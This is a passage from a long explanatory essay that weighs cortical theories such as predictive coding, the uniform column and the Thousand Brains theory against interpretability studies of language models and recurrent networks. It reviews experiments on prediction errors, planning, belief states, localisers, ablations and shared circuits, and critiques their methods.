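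It is also not settled whether the visual cortex predicts in time. *Spatial predictive coding in visual cortical neurons* describes recordings of up to 20,000 neurons in mice that had learned a series of images. New images produced a mismatch response, but familiar images in a new order did not. The researchers note that this fits Rao and Ballard's original model, which predicts across space. Farzaneh Najafi, interviewed for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Predicting the future or remembering the past?*, has found signals in mouse cortex that track the time since the last stimulus but do not predict the next one. A signal that grows while an animal waits can therefore be a kind of memory, even if it looks like anticipation.

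Westerberg and Roelfsema (2025), in *Hierarchical interactions between sensory cortices defy predictive coding*, make a broader case against predictive coding. They argue that the interactions within and between cortical areas during perception and shifts of attention don't match those it requires, and that rival theories, which they group under the name BELIEF, describe them better. The dispute resembles Dayan's dilemma over whether feedback should boost or suppress the activity that fits an interpretation.

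### Defenders look to movement

Defenders of predictive processing can reply that passively watching or listening to sequences is an odd way to test it, because an animal's own movements are a much better source of predictions. When a mouse runs, for example, the scene should flow past at a speed that matches its running.

Georg Keller's laboratory in Basel bases its argument on such mismatches. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* (Solyga and Keller) reports that neurons responded when sound stopped matching a mouse's running, and that a simultaneous visual mismatch could strengthen the response. *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller, 2026) reports scalp recordings from people, in whom mismatches between movement and vision produced larger responses than conventional oddballs did. This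 supports the idea that movement generates expectations, but scalp recordings can't show whether the neurons involved send errors forward.

Vasilevskaya and Keller (2026), in *A Functional Influence Based Circuit Motif*, tested the wiring more directly. Mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual tunnel, and the walls occasionally froze for a second. A frozen wall provides less visual motion than the mouse's running would normally produce, so the researchers treated the 15 per cent of neurons in laminae 2 and 3 that responded most to it as candidates for signalling negative errors. The 15 per cent that responded most to the sudden appearance of stripes were candidates for positive errors.

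Two versions of the theory make opposite predictions about how these neurons interact with the neurons, probably in lamina 5, that hold an area's current estimate. In the hierarchical version, the estimate neurons excite the positive-error neurons and inhibit the negative-error ones. In the non-hierarchical version, which allows areas to exchange predictions in any arrangement, they do the reverse. When the researchers activated one class of neurons in lamina 5 with light, positive-error neurons became more active and negative-error neurons less active, which contradicted the non-hierarchical version. But the influence in the other direction, from laminae 2 and 3 to lamina 5, contradicted the hierarchical version.

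The labels in this experiment rely on part of the theory, since a neuron that responds to stripes may just be detecting stripes. Still, the researchers specified in advance which results would count against each version, and both versions failed. They now propose to combine predictive processing with a joint embedding predictive architecture, a machine learning design in which a network predicts its own internal representation of an input instead of the raw input.

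Rao has revised his theory as well. *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex* (Rao, 2024) proposes that every cortical area estimates both the state of the world and possible actions, and that feedback from higher areas changes how activity in lower areas develops over time. This gives feedback a more flexible role than supplying a prediction for the lower level to subtract.

The OpenScope programme at the Allen Institute in Seattle aims to settle whether the many kinds of mismatch share one mechanism. One of the programme's founders says in The Transmitter's *A community-designed experiment tests open questions in predictive processing* that more than 50 scientists designed the experiment together. The founder suspects that the brain uses a "bag of models" and switches between them according to context.

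The Allen Institute's *OpenScope’s Predictive Processing Mesoscope Dataset* describes four kinds of session with mice, in which the expectation concerns a repeated pattern, the match between running and vision, a position in a sequence, or how long a stimulus lasts. The researchers can record the same neurons in several sessions to check whether a neuron that responds to one kind of mismatch also responds to the others. They began experiments in April 2025 and have released recordings from as recently as February 2026, but they are still uploading the complete files and have not announced an answer.

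### Can any result count against the theory?

Sprevak worries that defenders could protect predictive coding from almost any result. Nobody can test the theory unless they specify which neurons carry the errors, but if they do and the experiment fails, they can keep the algorithm and assign the errors to something else, such as other cells, a rhythm or the timing of spikes. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* (Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, 2025) describes one alternative that is already popular, in which the error arises in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives input, so there are no separate error neurons.

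Defenders can also use precision to explain a missing error, since the error may have had a low weight. Some writers even count an animal's whole body as a set of predictions, so having lungs amounts to expecting to stay above water. Sprevak objects that nothing an organism did could then conflict with the theory.

The worry applies to some defenders more than others. Vasilevskaya and Keller tested two versions of the theory and reported that both failed, so those versions were at least testable. Their revised model accommodates those results, so only new results can support it. Researchers looking for predictive coding in an artificial network likewise have to decide beforehand which connections should carry error signals and what should make those signals stop.

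### Language models learn by predicting

Language models meet the mildest claim by design. Training minimises

−log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the earlier example, a model that gives "with" a probability of 0.79 after "her unhappiness" has a loss of about 0.24 if "with" is correct. If the next word is "grew", to which it gave only 0.11, the loss is about 2.2.

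Training uses literal prediction errors. For each token in the vocabulary, the error is 1 − p if the token came next and −p if it didn't. If "with" came next, its error is 0.21, and the other two candidates have errors of −0.11 each. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, carries these errors from the last layer back towards the first to work out how each weight should change. In Rao and Ballard's model, errors travel the other way and also correct the current estimate. A language model in ordinary use doesn't compute the training errors.

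This match is not evidence for the cortical theories, because engineers chose prediction as the training goal. Hawkins deserves some credit for betting on prediction as a route to intelligence in 2004, years before it proved so productive, but statistical language models had already been predicting the next word for decades. A network can also develop features that resemble those of cortex without learning by predicting. InceptionV1, for example, learned its edge and curve detectors from labelled photographs.

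### Expectations beyond the next token

A model trained to predict the next token must represent something about that token by its last layer. Whether it also represents anything about later tokens is less obvious. In 2023 Koyena Pal and colleagues tried to predict upcoming tokens from a single vector inside GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. At the best layers, their predictions matched the model's own later predictions more than 48 per cent of the time.

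In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues distinguished two explanations for such information. A model might compute something now only because it will be useful later, or the features that help predict the next token might happen to help with later tokens too. They found clear advance computation in a transformer trained on an artificial task that required it. In small language models, the second explanation accounted for most of the effect, though advance computation seemed to grow with scale.

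Interventions provide stronger evidence of planning. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Without intervention, it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". The planned word therefore affected the words leading up to it.

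An expectation can also concern something that never appears in the text. Suppose a machine has two settings and stays in one of them. In setting A it prints a 1 nine times in ten, and in setting B half the time. An observer who starts undecided and sees a 1 should raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.64, and a second 1 should raise it to 0.76. This running estimate, called a belief state, contains everything in the past outputs that helps to predict future ones.

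In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from machines of this general type, whose hidden settings changed over time. Although the transformers saw only the printed symbols, a linear map could recover the correct belief state from the residual stream, including the fractal pattern that the possible belief states form for one of the machines. For another machine, different belief states sometimes gave the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer still represented these states differently, mostly by spreading the information over several layers.

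In a less abstract case from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's activity, and when they edited this internal representation of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

These results fit the claim that internal states carry expectations, though a model might have relied on shallow patterns in the sequence instead. George and Hawkins's model of cortex also tracks probabilities over hidden causes. But the same result follows from the mathematics of prediction, without reference to a brain, because a good predictor has to distinguish pasts that lead to different futures.

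### Why a transformer has nowhere to send a prediction

Rao and Ballard's model needs several exchanges between levels. The higher level sends down a prediction, the lower level returns an error, and the estimate improves a little each time. A standard transformer runs each layer once for each token. Layer 10 can use what layers 1 to 9 have added to the residual stream, but it can't use anything layer 20 computes in the same pass.

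Generating text adds a loop, because each generated token becomes the model's next input and passes through every layer again. This loop carries very little information, at most 17 bits per token with a vocabulary of 128,000, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers. Attention also lets each layer use earlier tokens, but only through their vectors at the same depth, so information from a late layer can reach an early one only through the generated token.

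That token becomes the next piece of text, not a prediction for the lower layers to check. When the model reads a prompt instead of generating, its predictions aren't fed back at all. If it predicts "with" and the user has written "grew", the vector that enters the first layer for "grew" is the same as if the model had predicted "grew".

A transformer could still compute an error in its later layers. At "grew", attention could retrieve information from the previous position, where the middle layers had already begun to favour "with", and later units could respond to the difference. Training doesn't prevent this, but the prediction would not have cancelled any of the incoming input.

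In predictive coding, an error unit responds to an input after it arrives, and responds less if the model expected it. It isn't clear that any language model has such units. Callum McDougall and colleagues described a related and well-documented behaviour, copy suppression, in 2023. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of a small GPT-2 tend to predict a second "love". One attention head in a late layer attends to the first "love" and lowers the score for repeating it, which makes "war" more likely. Copy suppression accounted for about 77 per cent of this head's effect. Unlike an error unit, the head acts before the next token arrives, and it suppresses a predicted output rather than responding to an input.

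A search for such units would need the same care as the oddball experiments. Unexpected words tend to be rare, and expected words have often appeared a moment earlier, so a unit that only detects rare or new words would look like an error unit. A fair test would use the same word in contexts that make it likely and unlikely, with equal repetition in both, and then ablate the unit to see how later layers use its signal. Guo and colleagues' semantic prediction errors don't show whether such units exist, because the researchers calculated those errors themselves to predict brain activity.

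### Networks that develop error signals

Recurrent networks have loops that transformers lack, since each step's activity feeds into the next. In 2022 Abdullahi Ali and colleagues trained recurrent networks on predictable sequences of handwritten digits, only to save energy. Energy use depended on the total input to each unit, and the networks could not switch off the incoming images. They learned to inhibit the pixels they predicted would come next. Some units carried the predictions, and others carried the prediction errors.

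This is the clearest case of a network developing predictive coding without explicit instructions. But the training goal leaves few alternatives, because when input uses energy, arrives regardless and follows a pattern, the way to save energy is to cancel the predictable part. The division of labour between units is more informative, because the training goal didn't specify it. The argument may not carry over to the brain, where sending the predictions also uses energy.

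Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, trained single-layer recurrent networks without the energy cost or a prediction objective. They converted 700 Bach compositions into sequences of 12 on-or-off values, one for each note of the scale, and added random noise. The networks learned to recover the current notes from the noisy version. The researchers then froze the weights and trained a linear readout to predict the next notes from the networks' activity.

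In a network with 64 units and moderate noise, this readout did better than a linear model given the exact current notes but no earlier ones, and worse than a network trained to predict. It beat the linear model only when the standard deviation of the noise was between 0.15 and 0.4, because retaining earlier input was unnecessary when the input was almost clean and difficult when it was very noisy.

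The network's activity also changed more when the notes were surprising. In one piece, the correlation between the sizes of the change and the prediction error was 0.85. Most of that correlation came from the music itself, since large changes in the notes produce large changes in activity whether or not they were expected. With this effect removed, the average correlation peaked at 0.29 for networks of this size.

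Gupta and Tabas also found that a linear readout could recover the prediction errors better from the network than from the two most recent noisy inputs. This is weaker evidence of an error signal than it seems, because the network retains information from more than two inputs and may just have a cleaner estimate of the current notes.

The network has one layer, no higher area and no designated error units, yet it shows two of the signs that neuroscientists often take as evidence for predictive processing. This supports the idea that perceiving well in noise requires expectations. It also weakens the case for predictive coding in particular, because a system can show these signs without sending errors up a hierarchy.

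Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, did use a hierarchy. Their network has five layers of 700 units, with connections running up, down and within each layer. It first receives an image of a digit for 10 time steps and then a label at the top for another 15, with the image still present. Each layer learns from its own activity a, without backpropagation through the others. It minimises

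log(1 + exp(‖a‖² − θ)) when the label matches the image

log(1 + exp(θ − ‖a‖²)) when it doesn't

where θ is a threshold. A matching label therefore trains the layer to be quiet, and a wrong one trains it to be active. The network classified 95 per cent of test images correctly, by trying every label and choosing the one that produced the least activity.

The training goal thus builds in the quiet response to expected input and the surge of activity when input is unexpected, but not the order in which they appear. Although the label enters at the top, the activity for matching and mismatching labels diverged first in the early layers and later in the deeper ones. For matching pairs, the input from below mostly opposed the input from above and from within the layer, so the separate signals nearly cancelled. Smith and colleagues compare this upward cascade to recordings from mouse visual cortex.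 The network produces the cascade without dedicated error units, so finding one in cortex is poor evidence that cortex has such units.

### Reward errors and the borrowed name of dopamine

A different kind of prediction error concerns success instead of sensory input. Experiments on monkeys in the 1990s showed that many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is unexpected and pause when an expected reward fails to arrive. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this with temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science. The learner keeps an estimate V of future reward. The error is any reward R that has just arrived plus the change in that estimate from one step to the next:

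δ = R + γV(now) − V(before)

The factor γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, a step that raises the expected chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 gives an error of 0.4.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for both predicted value and prediction error in language models solving problems. They trained small probes on the models' activity and kept only the inputs each probe relied on most. Less than 1 per cent of the coordinates in a layer were enough to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and they called these "value neurons". To find prediction errors, they restarted the model many times from each paragraph break in its answer and counted how often it succeeded. They called the coordinates that best tracked changes in this success rate "dopamine neurons". In the examples they show, one such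 coordinate peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when it makes a logical mistake.

In a model with seven billion parameters, setting the top 1 per cent of value coordinates to zero in one early layer at a time reduced accuracy on maths problems from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across the four layers tested. Removing random coordinates left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. Removing value coordinates from an early layer barely changed performance on two tests of factual recall, but it made the dopamine coordinates in later layers much worse at tracking reward errors.

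Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary. The selected coordinates may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity, and removing those could damage a model whatever they represent. The contrast with factual recall could also arise because a maths solution is much longer than a factual answer, which gives small faults more chances to accumulate. The search method also made the result more likely, because the researchers trained probes to find these two quantities and then named the coordinates after them. There is better evidence that reward information sits in a few coordinates than that the model uses it as a brain uses dopamine.

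Even a perfect match with dopamine neurons would not support the cortical theories. These neurons lie in the midbrain, among the subcortical areas that Dayan complained Hawkins had ignored. Karl Friston, the most prominent advocate of predictive coding, has proposed that dopamine signals the precision of sensory errors, so units that track errors in expected reward would fit the rival account of dopamine better than his.

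## One repeated circuit or specialised parts

Hawkins and Kurzweil believe the cortex runs a single algorithm everywhere. Some neuroscientists instead emphasise its specialised regions. Damage to one part of the cortex can destroy a person's language but spare their arithmetic, and brain scans show regions that respond mainly to faces or to numbers. A trained network could therefore resemble the cortex by repeating one circuit throughout or by developing specialised parts.

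### Mountcastle's uniform cortex

The idea of a single algorithm goes back to the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In 1957 he reported that neurons stacked vertically in the touch cortex of cats tend to respond to the same kind of stimulus on the same patch of the body. He called such a stack a column. In a 1978 essay he proposed that columns perform the same basic operation throughout the cortex. On this view, visual cortex differs from auditory cortex mainly because its signals come from the eye.

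Some of the evidence supports him. In 1980 Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted neurons in narrow strips through the full depth of the cortex. They found about 110 per strip in every area and species they examined, except primate V1, which had about two and a half times as many. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as V1 neurons do, although their arrangement was less orderly.

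But the uniformity is only approximate. In 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold between primate species. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared gene activity in a visual and a motor area of mouse cortex. The two areas shared most of their inhibitory neuron types, but most excitatory types occurred in only one area.

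A uniform circuit is compatible with specialised regions, because the same circuit can learn different things from different input. Most literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, although writing is too recent for evolution to have prepared a region for it. This makes the uniformity claim hard to test, since its defenders can attribute any difference between regions to the input those regions receive. A stricter version of the claim predicts that a network could use the same weights at every stage with little loss in performance. If the parts are specialised, removing one set of units should impair one ability and spare the others.

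### Whole objects in every column

Hawkins kept the idea of a uniform column but changed his mind about what it does. In the Thousand Brains theory, which he and his colleagues set out in 2019, every column learns models of whole objects. A column that receives signals from a fingertip registers a feature, such as a curved edge, and tracks where the finger is on the object. As the finger moves, the column learns which features lie at which locations. Hawkins suggests that columns track location with neurons similar to grid cells.

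Columns then combine their results through long-range connections, a process Hawkins calls voting. Suppose one finger feels a handle, which could belong to a cup, a jug or a bag. A second feels a round rim, which fits a cup, a jug or a bowl, and a third feels a shape that fits only a cup or a bowl. Only the cup fits all three. A single finger could reach the same answer by moving from place to place.

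On this view, the old hierarchy, in which only the highest levels recognise objects, is no longer central. Columns in V1 also model objects, and higher areas may do so on a larger scale. There is little direct evidence for this. In 2021 Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang reported grid cells in the touch cortex of rats, but the rats were walking around an enclosure, not exploring an object by touch.

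A network built on Hawkins's later theory would represent whole objects, and locations on them, even in modules close to the input. InceptionV1 detects windows and wheels first and cars later, which fits his 2004 theory better. A defender could reply that the later theory concerns moving sensors, which InceptionV1 lacks. Either way, the car circuit can't support both theories, and Hawkins had already adopted the later one when Olah and colleagues described the circuit in 2020.

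### The same block in every layer

Each transformer layer applies the same weights to every token. Across layers, the arrangement of attention and feed-forward steps repeats, but the weights differ. Engineers chose both kinds of repetition, so neither is evidence for Mountcastle's proposal. Training determines whether the layers come to do different things.

Different layers of a language model clearly do different jobs. In Llama 2, the second layer's attention step helps join fragments into words, while a head in a late layer of GPT-2 suppresses words that would repeat earlier ones. Yet layers may not need different weights for much of what they do. In 2019 Zhenzhong Lan and colleagues introduced ALBERT, a version of BERT whose layers all share one set of weights. Sharing them lowered a 12-layer model's average score on five language tests by only about two percentage points. Each pass through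 the shared layer can still have a different effect, because the previous pass has changed its input. Mountcastle proposed something close to this for the cortex. ALBERT shows that such a system can work, but it doesn't show that the cortex is one.

### The transformer as a model of the column

König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, reverse the usual direction of comparison and use the transformer as a guide to the cortical column. Their analogy depends on how attention works. For each token, an attention step computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It then adds to token i

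Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

and d is the length of each query. The better token i's query matches token j's key, the more of token j's value the step adds. König and Negrello propose these counterparts, among others:

| Transformer | Cortex |
|---|---|
| Token | One column |
| Input vector | Signals from the thalamus |
| Value | Signals from lamina 4 to laminae 2 and 3 |
| Query | Feedback from other areas, arriving in lamina 1 |
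| Key | Sideways signals in laminae 2, 3 and 5 |
| Attention weight | One signal multiplying the effect of another |

They call this a structured hypothesis and don't claim that the cortex carries out the equations. The analogy is also inexact. In a language model, queries, keys and values all come from vectors at the same depth, whereas the proposed cortical query includes feedback from higher areas, which a transformer layer never receives. Input from the thalamus may account for only 10 to 15 per cent of the synapses on the neurons that receive it.

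One test would be to silence the feedback to lamina 1. If this feedback acts as a query, silencing it should change which signals a column takes from its neighbours, but not what those signals encode. Another test would be to check whether feedback multiplies a neuron's response or adds to it. Suppose feedback raises the response to a strong signal from 10 to 15. A response of 4 to a weaker signal should then rise to 6 if feedback multiplies, or to 9 if it adds.

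Finding multiplication in the cortex would not be enough to support the transformer analogy, because neuroscientists have used multiplication in models of attention for decades. The claim that different laminae handle queries, keys and values is more distinctive, and an experiment could refute it. For now, the analogy uses transformers to make predictions about the brain, so it does not count as a cortical prediction that transformers have confirmed.

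### A language network in language models

Neuroscientists find specialised regions with a functional localiser. To find a person's language regions, they compare scans taken while the person reads sentences with scans taken while the person reads lists of non-words, such as "umly" and "lond". Both tasks involve looking at letters, so the difference in activity mostly reflects language.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localiser to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 words long, and recorded the activity after each layer. They then scored every unit with

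t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where m₁ and m₂ are its average activity for sentences and non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The highest-scoring units became the model's "language network". A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 units in each has 131,072 units, so the top 1 per cent is about 1,300. These units are coordinates of the residual stream, so each may mix several features.

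In ten of the models, the researchers set the selected units to zero. With 1 per cent of its units zeroed this way, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with little but the word "fool", though it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were zeroed. Zeroing just 0.125 per cent of the units lowered scores on three sets of language tests, with an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

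On new material, the selected units responded most to sentences, less to unconnected words or grammatical nonsense, and least to unconnected non-words. Human language regions show a similar pattern. Small sets of these units also had higher brain alignment than small random sets.

However, people who have lost their language can often still do arithmetic or work out what someone else believes. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't do either without their language units, because a model without them can't understand any question asked in words. The ablations show that the units are important, but not that they serve only language.

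### The problem of outlier units

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer another explanation for the damage. Language models have a few outlier units whose activity can be 20 times larger than that of others in the same layer. Even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localiser tends to select outliers, setting them to zero would do great damage whatever they represent. Random controls would rarely reveal the problem because they would include few outliers. If 100 of the 131,072 units were outliers, a random 1 per cent would contain about one.

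Hanna and colleagues argue that the localiser tends to find outliers because large activity produces large differences. This part of the argument is doubtful, because the t-statistic divides the difference by the variation. A unit that averages 1.2 for sentences and 1.0 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases, has a t of about 4.4, and multiplying all its activity by 20 leaves t unchanged.

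The localiser could still select outliers for a different reason. In 2022 Giovanni Puccetti and colleagues linked outliers in BERT and a related model to how often tokens occur in the training text. Non-words break into unusual sequences of fragments, so outlier units might respond differently to non-words and sentences for reasons unrelated to grammar or meaning. A better control would choose random units with equally large activity and replace that activity with typical values instead of zero.

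### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues looked for specialisation without a localiser. They tested the distinction between formal and functional competence that Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence means getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Functional competence means using language to do things such as reason or recall facts. In people, this also involves brain regions outside the language network.

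The study covered five models and ten main tasks, half of them formal. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of connections between a model's components that preserved at least 85 per cent of its performance. They replaced the activity passing through the other connections with activity from an altered input, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet".

If one language network served all the formal tasks, their circuits should overlap heavily. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number in at least one of them. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, and 0.11 for both pairs of functional tasks and mixed pairs. Much of what the circuits shared was a set of feed-forward components, spread through all the layers, that every task used.

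The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's normal performance it recovered. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which one the circuit came from. When the researchers grouped tasks by these scores, all the formal tasks ended up together. Circuits for grammar therefore have something in common, but most of them still recover little of the model's performance on another grammatical task.

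Narrower comparisons show more sharing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports shared units across types of agreement. The amount of overlap researchers find within a domain therefore depends partly on how similar their tasks are.

### Social reasoning and arithmetic

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localisers for two other human brain networks. One responds more to hard problems than to easy ones, so they compared hard and easy arithmetic. The other responds when people think about what others believe, so they compared stories about someone with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for arithmetic and four of ten for beliefs.

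*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Across six sets of questions, removing the top 1 per cent of units did not do significantly more damage than removing random units or the least active ones. On one set of maths problems, removing the least active units did the most damage. The arithmetic units also mattered more for questions about beliefs than the belief units did. The belief localiser uses only ten stories of each kind, so it may be too crude for models.

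A more recent study found much clearer separation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem had two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each unit in the feed-forward layers by

(activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × gradient

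where the gradient is how strongly the unit's activity affects the model's preference for the right answer. A high score therefore requires a unit both to register the change and to influence the answer.

The top 0.1 per cent of units for two tasks overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average if the tasks belonged to the same domain and by 3.0 per cent if they didn't. Han and colleagues then took the top units for one task and, while the model solved a different task, gave them the activity they would have had on that problem's altered version. Accuracy fell by these average amounts, in percentage points:

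| Domain of the units | Other tasks in the domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

This kind of swap tends to produce small effects across domains. A unit that tracks whether a noun is plural probably has about the same activity for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so the swap barely changes it even if the model relies on it for arithmetic. Han and colleagues also set language units to zero in one model, which lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points elsewhere. The separation therefore remains, though the effect is smaller.

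The choice of tasks also contributes to the grouping, because some tasks are near-duplicates. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and eight of the twenty formal tasks are sums written in digits or words. But near-duplicates don't explain all of the grouping, because arithmetic also shared more units with computer code than with physical reasoning. Han and colleagues found that similar prompt wording didn't account for it either. In GPT-2, which fails the reasoning tasks, only language stood apart.

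Even if this separation is real, it differs from the arrangement of cortical areas. Units for different domains are in the same middle and late layers, and only the language units are also common in early layers. A vision network provides a closer parallel to a specialised region. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise both faces and objects developed largely separate sets of units for the two, although nothing in its design required this.

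### An audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) checked how much such findings depend on how researchers measure them. They examined 17 language models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models have units specialised for particular languages. They ranked units by activity times gradient, removed the top ones for Chinese or English, and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. Removing the Chinese units worsened prediction of Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English units worsened prediction of English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

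Whether models appear to have specialised units for Chinese but not for English depends on how the units are ranked. The first ranking suggested this pattern, but when the team ranked units by how much more active they were for one language, each language passed in seven of the nine models tested. The two rankings select different units because a unit can be very active during English text without affecting the model's predictions. The evidence that languages are separated to some extent is more secure, since the sum of the two effects under the first ranking was positive in every model.

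Number raises a similar problem. Some monkey neurons respond most to one number, such as five, and less to its neighbours, which gives a bell-shaped tuning curve. Other neurons, and many units, respond more strongly as numbers grow. Researchers often look for number units by correlating activity with the size of the number, but this misses bell-shaped tuning. If a unit's responses to the numbers 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, even though the unit is tuned to three.

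When Wu and colleagues used a method that allows for curves, they found bell-shaped units in every model. These were common among the 30 best-tuned units in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent among those in the Qwen models. Many had a similar curve whether the number was written as "17" or "seventeen", so they were not just detecting particular tokens. Someone using only the first method would have concluded that language models lack the kind of tuning found in monkeys.

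The third problem arises when researchers search thousands of units for the one most selective for a concept, perhaps looking for a counterpart to concept cells. The top unit's score is partly luck, because it includes any noise that happened to raise it. In one representative model, the best units separated their concept from others by about 6 standard deviations on the examples used to choose them, but by only about 2 on new examples. Wu and colleagues describe this as roughly halving, but these figures show a fall of two-thirds. Some units did worse on new examples than units chosen for made-up concepts. Forcing a highly selective unit to stay active also spoiled the model's output instead of making it write about the concept.

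### What a localiser would find without specialisation

A localiser would return units even from a network with no specialised ones, because it ranks every unit and keeps the top 1 per cent. If no unit responded differently to sentences and non-words, chance alone would give the selected units t values above about 2.3. In a network with random weights the values could be much higher, because sentences and non-words consist of different tokens and so produce different activity.

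In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) ran the language localiser on untrained transformers. The units selected from a small untrained model reproduced some response patterns of human language regions, such as greater sensitivity to differences in words than in syntax. Their average brain alignment was higher than that of the trained models in the comparison. Finding such units, even with brain-like responses, is therefore not evidence that training produced a language network.

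Ablation is better evidence, but an untrained model can't serve as the control because it has no language ability to lose. A suitable control would remove the units in a trained model that best separate two arbitrary categories, such as sentences about ships and sentences about gardens. If that damaged grammar as much as removing the language units did, the language localiser would have found generally important units. Jamaa and colleagues found something similar, in that arithmetic units mattered more for beliefs than belief units did.

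Specialisation has a better claim than uniformity to be a prediction that was made in advance and could have failed. Neuroscientists described these brain networks long before anyone looked for them in language models, and several of the tests failed. However, Han and colleagues note that many of their 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a guess.

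The rival explanation is that tasks share units when they need the same information. It predicts that sums in digits and sums in words will share units, whether or not they overlap in the brain. It also explains why code groups with arithmetic, as it does in human brain scans, because many of the short programs in the study involve calculation. To separate the two accounts, researchers need tasks that are alike in structure but use different brain regions. The stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs meet this requirement, but the localisers have given some of their least consistent results on them.

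## Do shared tasks force shared solutions?

Tasks that need the same information tend to share units, and some neuroscientists extend this reasoning to brains. If a task largely determines its good solutions, a brain and a network that both perform it should arrive at similar ones. A correct theory of the brain's solution would then also apply to the network's. Cortical theorists need an argument like this because Hawkins and Kurzweil wrote about cortex, and nothing else obviously connects their claims to a transformer.

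### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A hard task has few good solutions.
2. Brains and networks face similar tasks and learn from similar data.
3. Learning, or evolution, finds one of these solutions in both.
4. The cortical theory correctly describes the brain's solution.

All four premises have to be true, so modest doubts about each can make the whole set unlikely. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 0.7, assuming the earlier ones, would give all four together only 0.24. For predictive coding, single-neuron recordings have already made the last premise doubtful.

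Even if the argument is sound, it is a problem for cortical theories. If the task determines the solution, someone who understood the task well enough could work it out without studying a brain. The task would then explain the match, and the cortex would be a useful example that neuroscientists happened to examine first.

### Few solutions to hard tasks

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the first premise the contravariance principle. For networks of a given size, harder tasks have a narrower range of solutions. Almost any network can tell a black image from a white one, but few can name a thousand kinds of object. The solutions can still differ in detail, as any two brains do. In a companion paper, *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins argue that researchers should compare a model with a brain by the same standards they use to compare one animal's brain with another's.

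In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the principle for networks whose layers apply weights and then a function such as ReLU. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map with offsets turns one network's activity into the other's. Strong alignment requires single units to match one to one, apart from their scale. Their first theorem is that weak alignment at two successive layers guarantees strong alignment at the earlier one, for every unit that the task uses.

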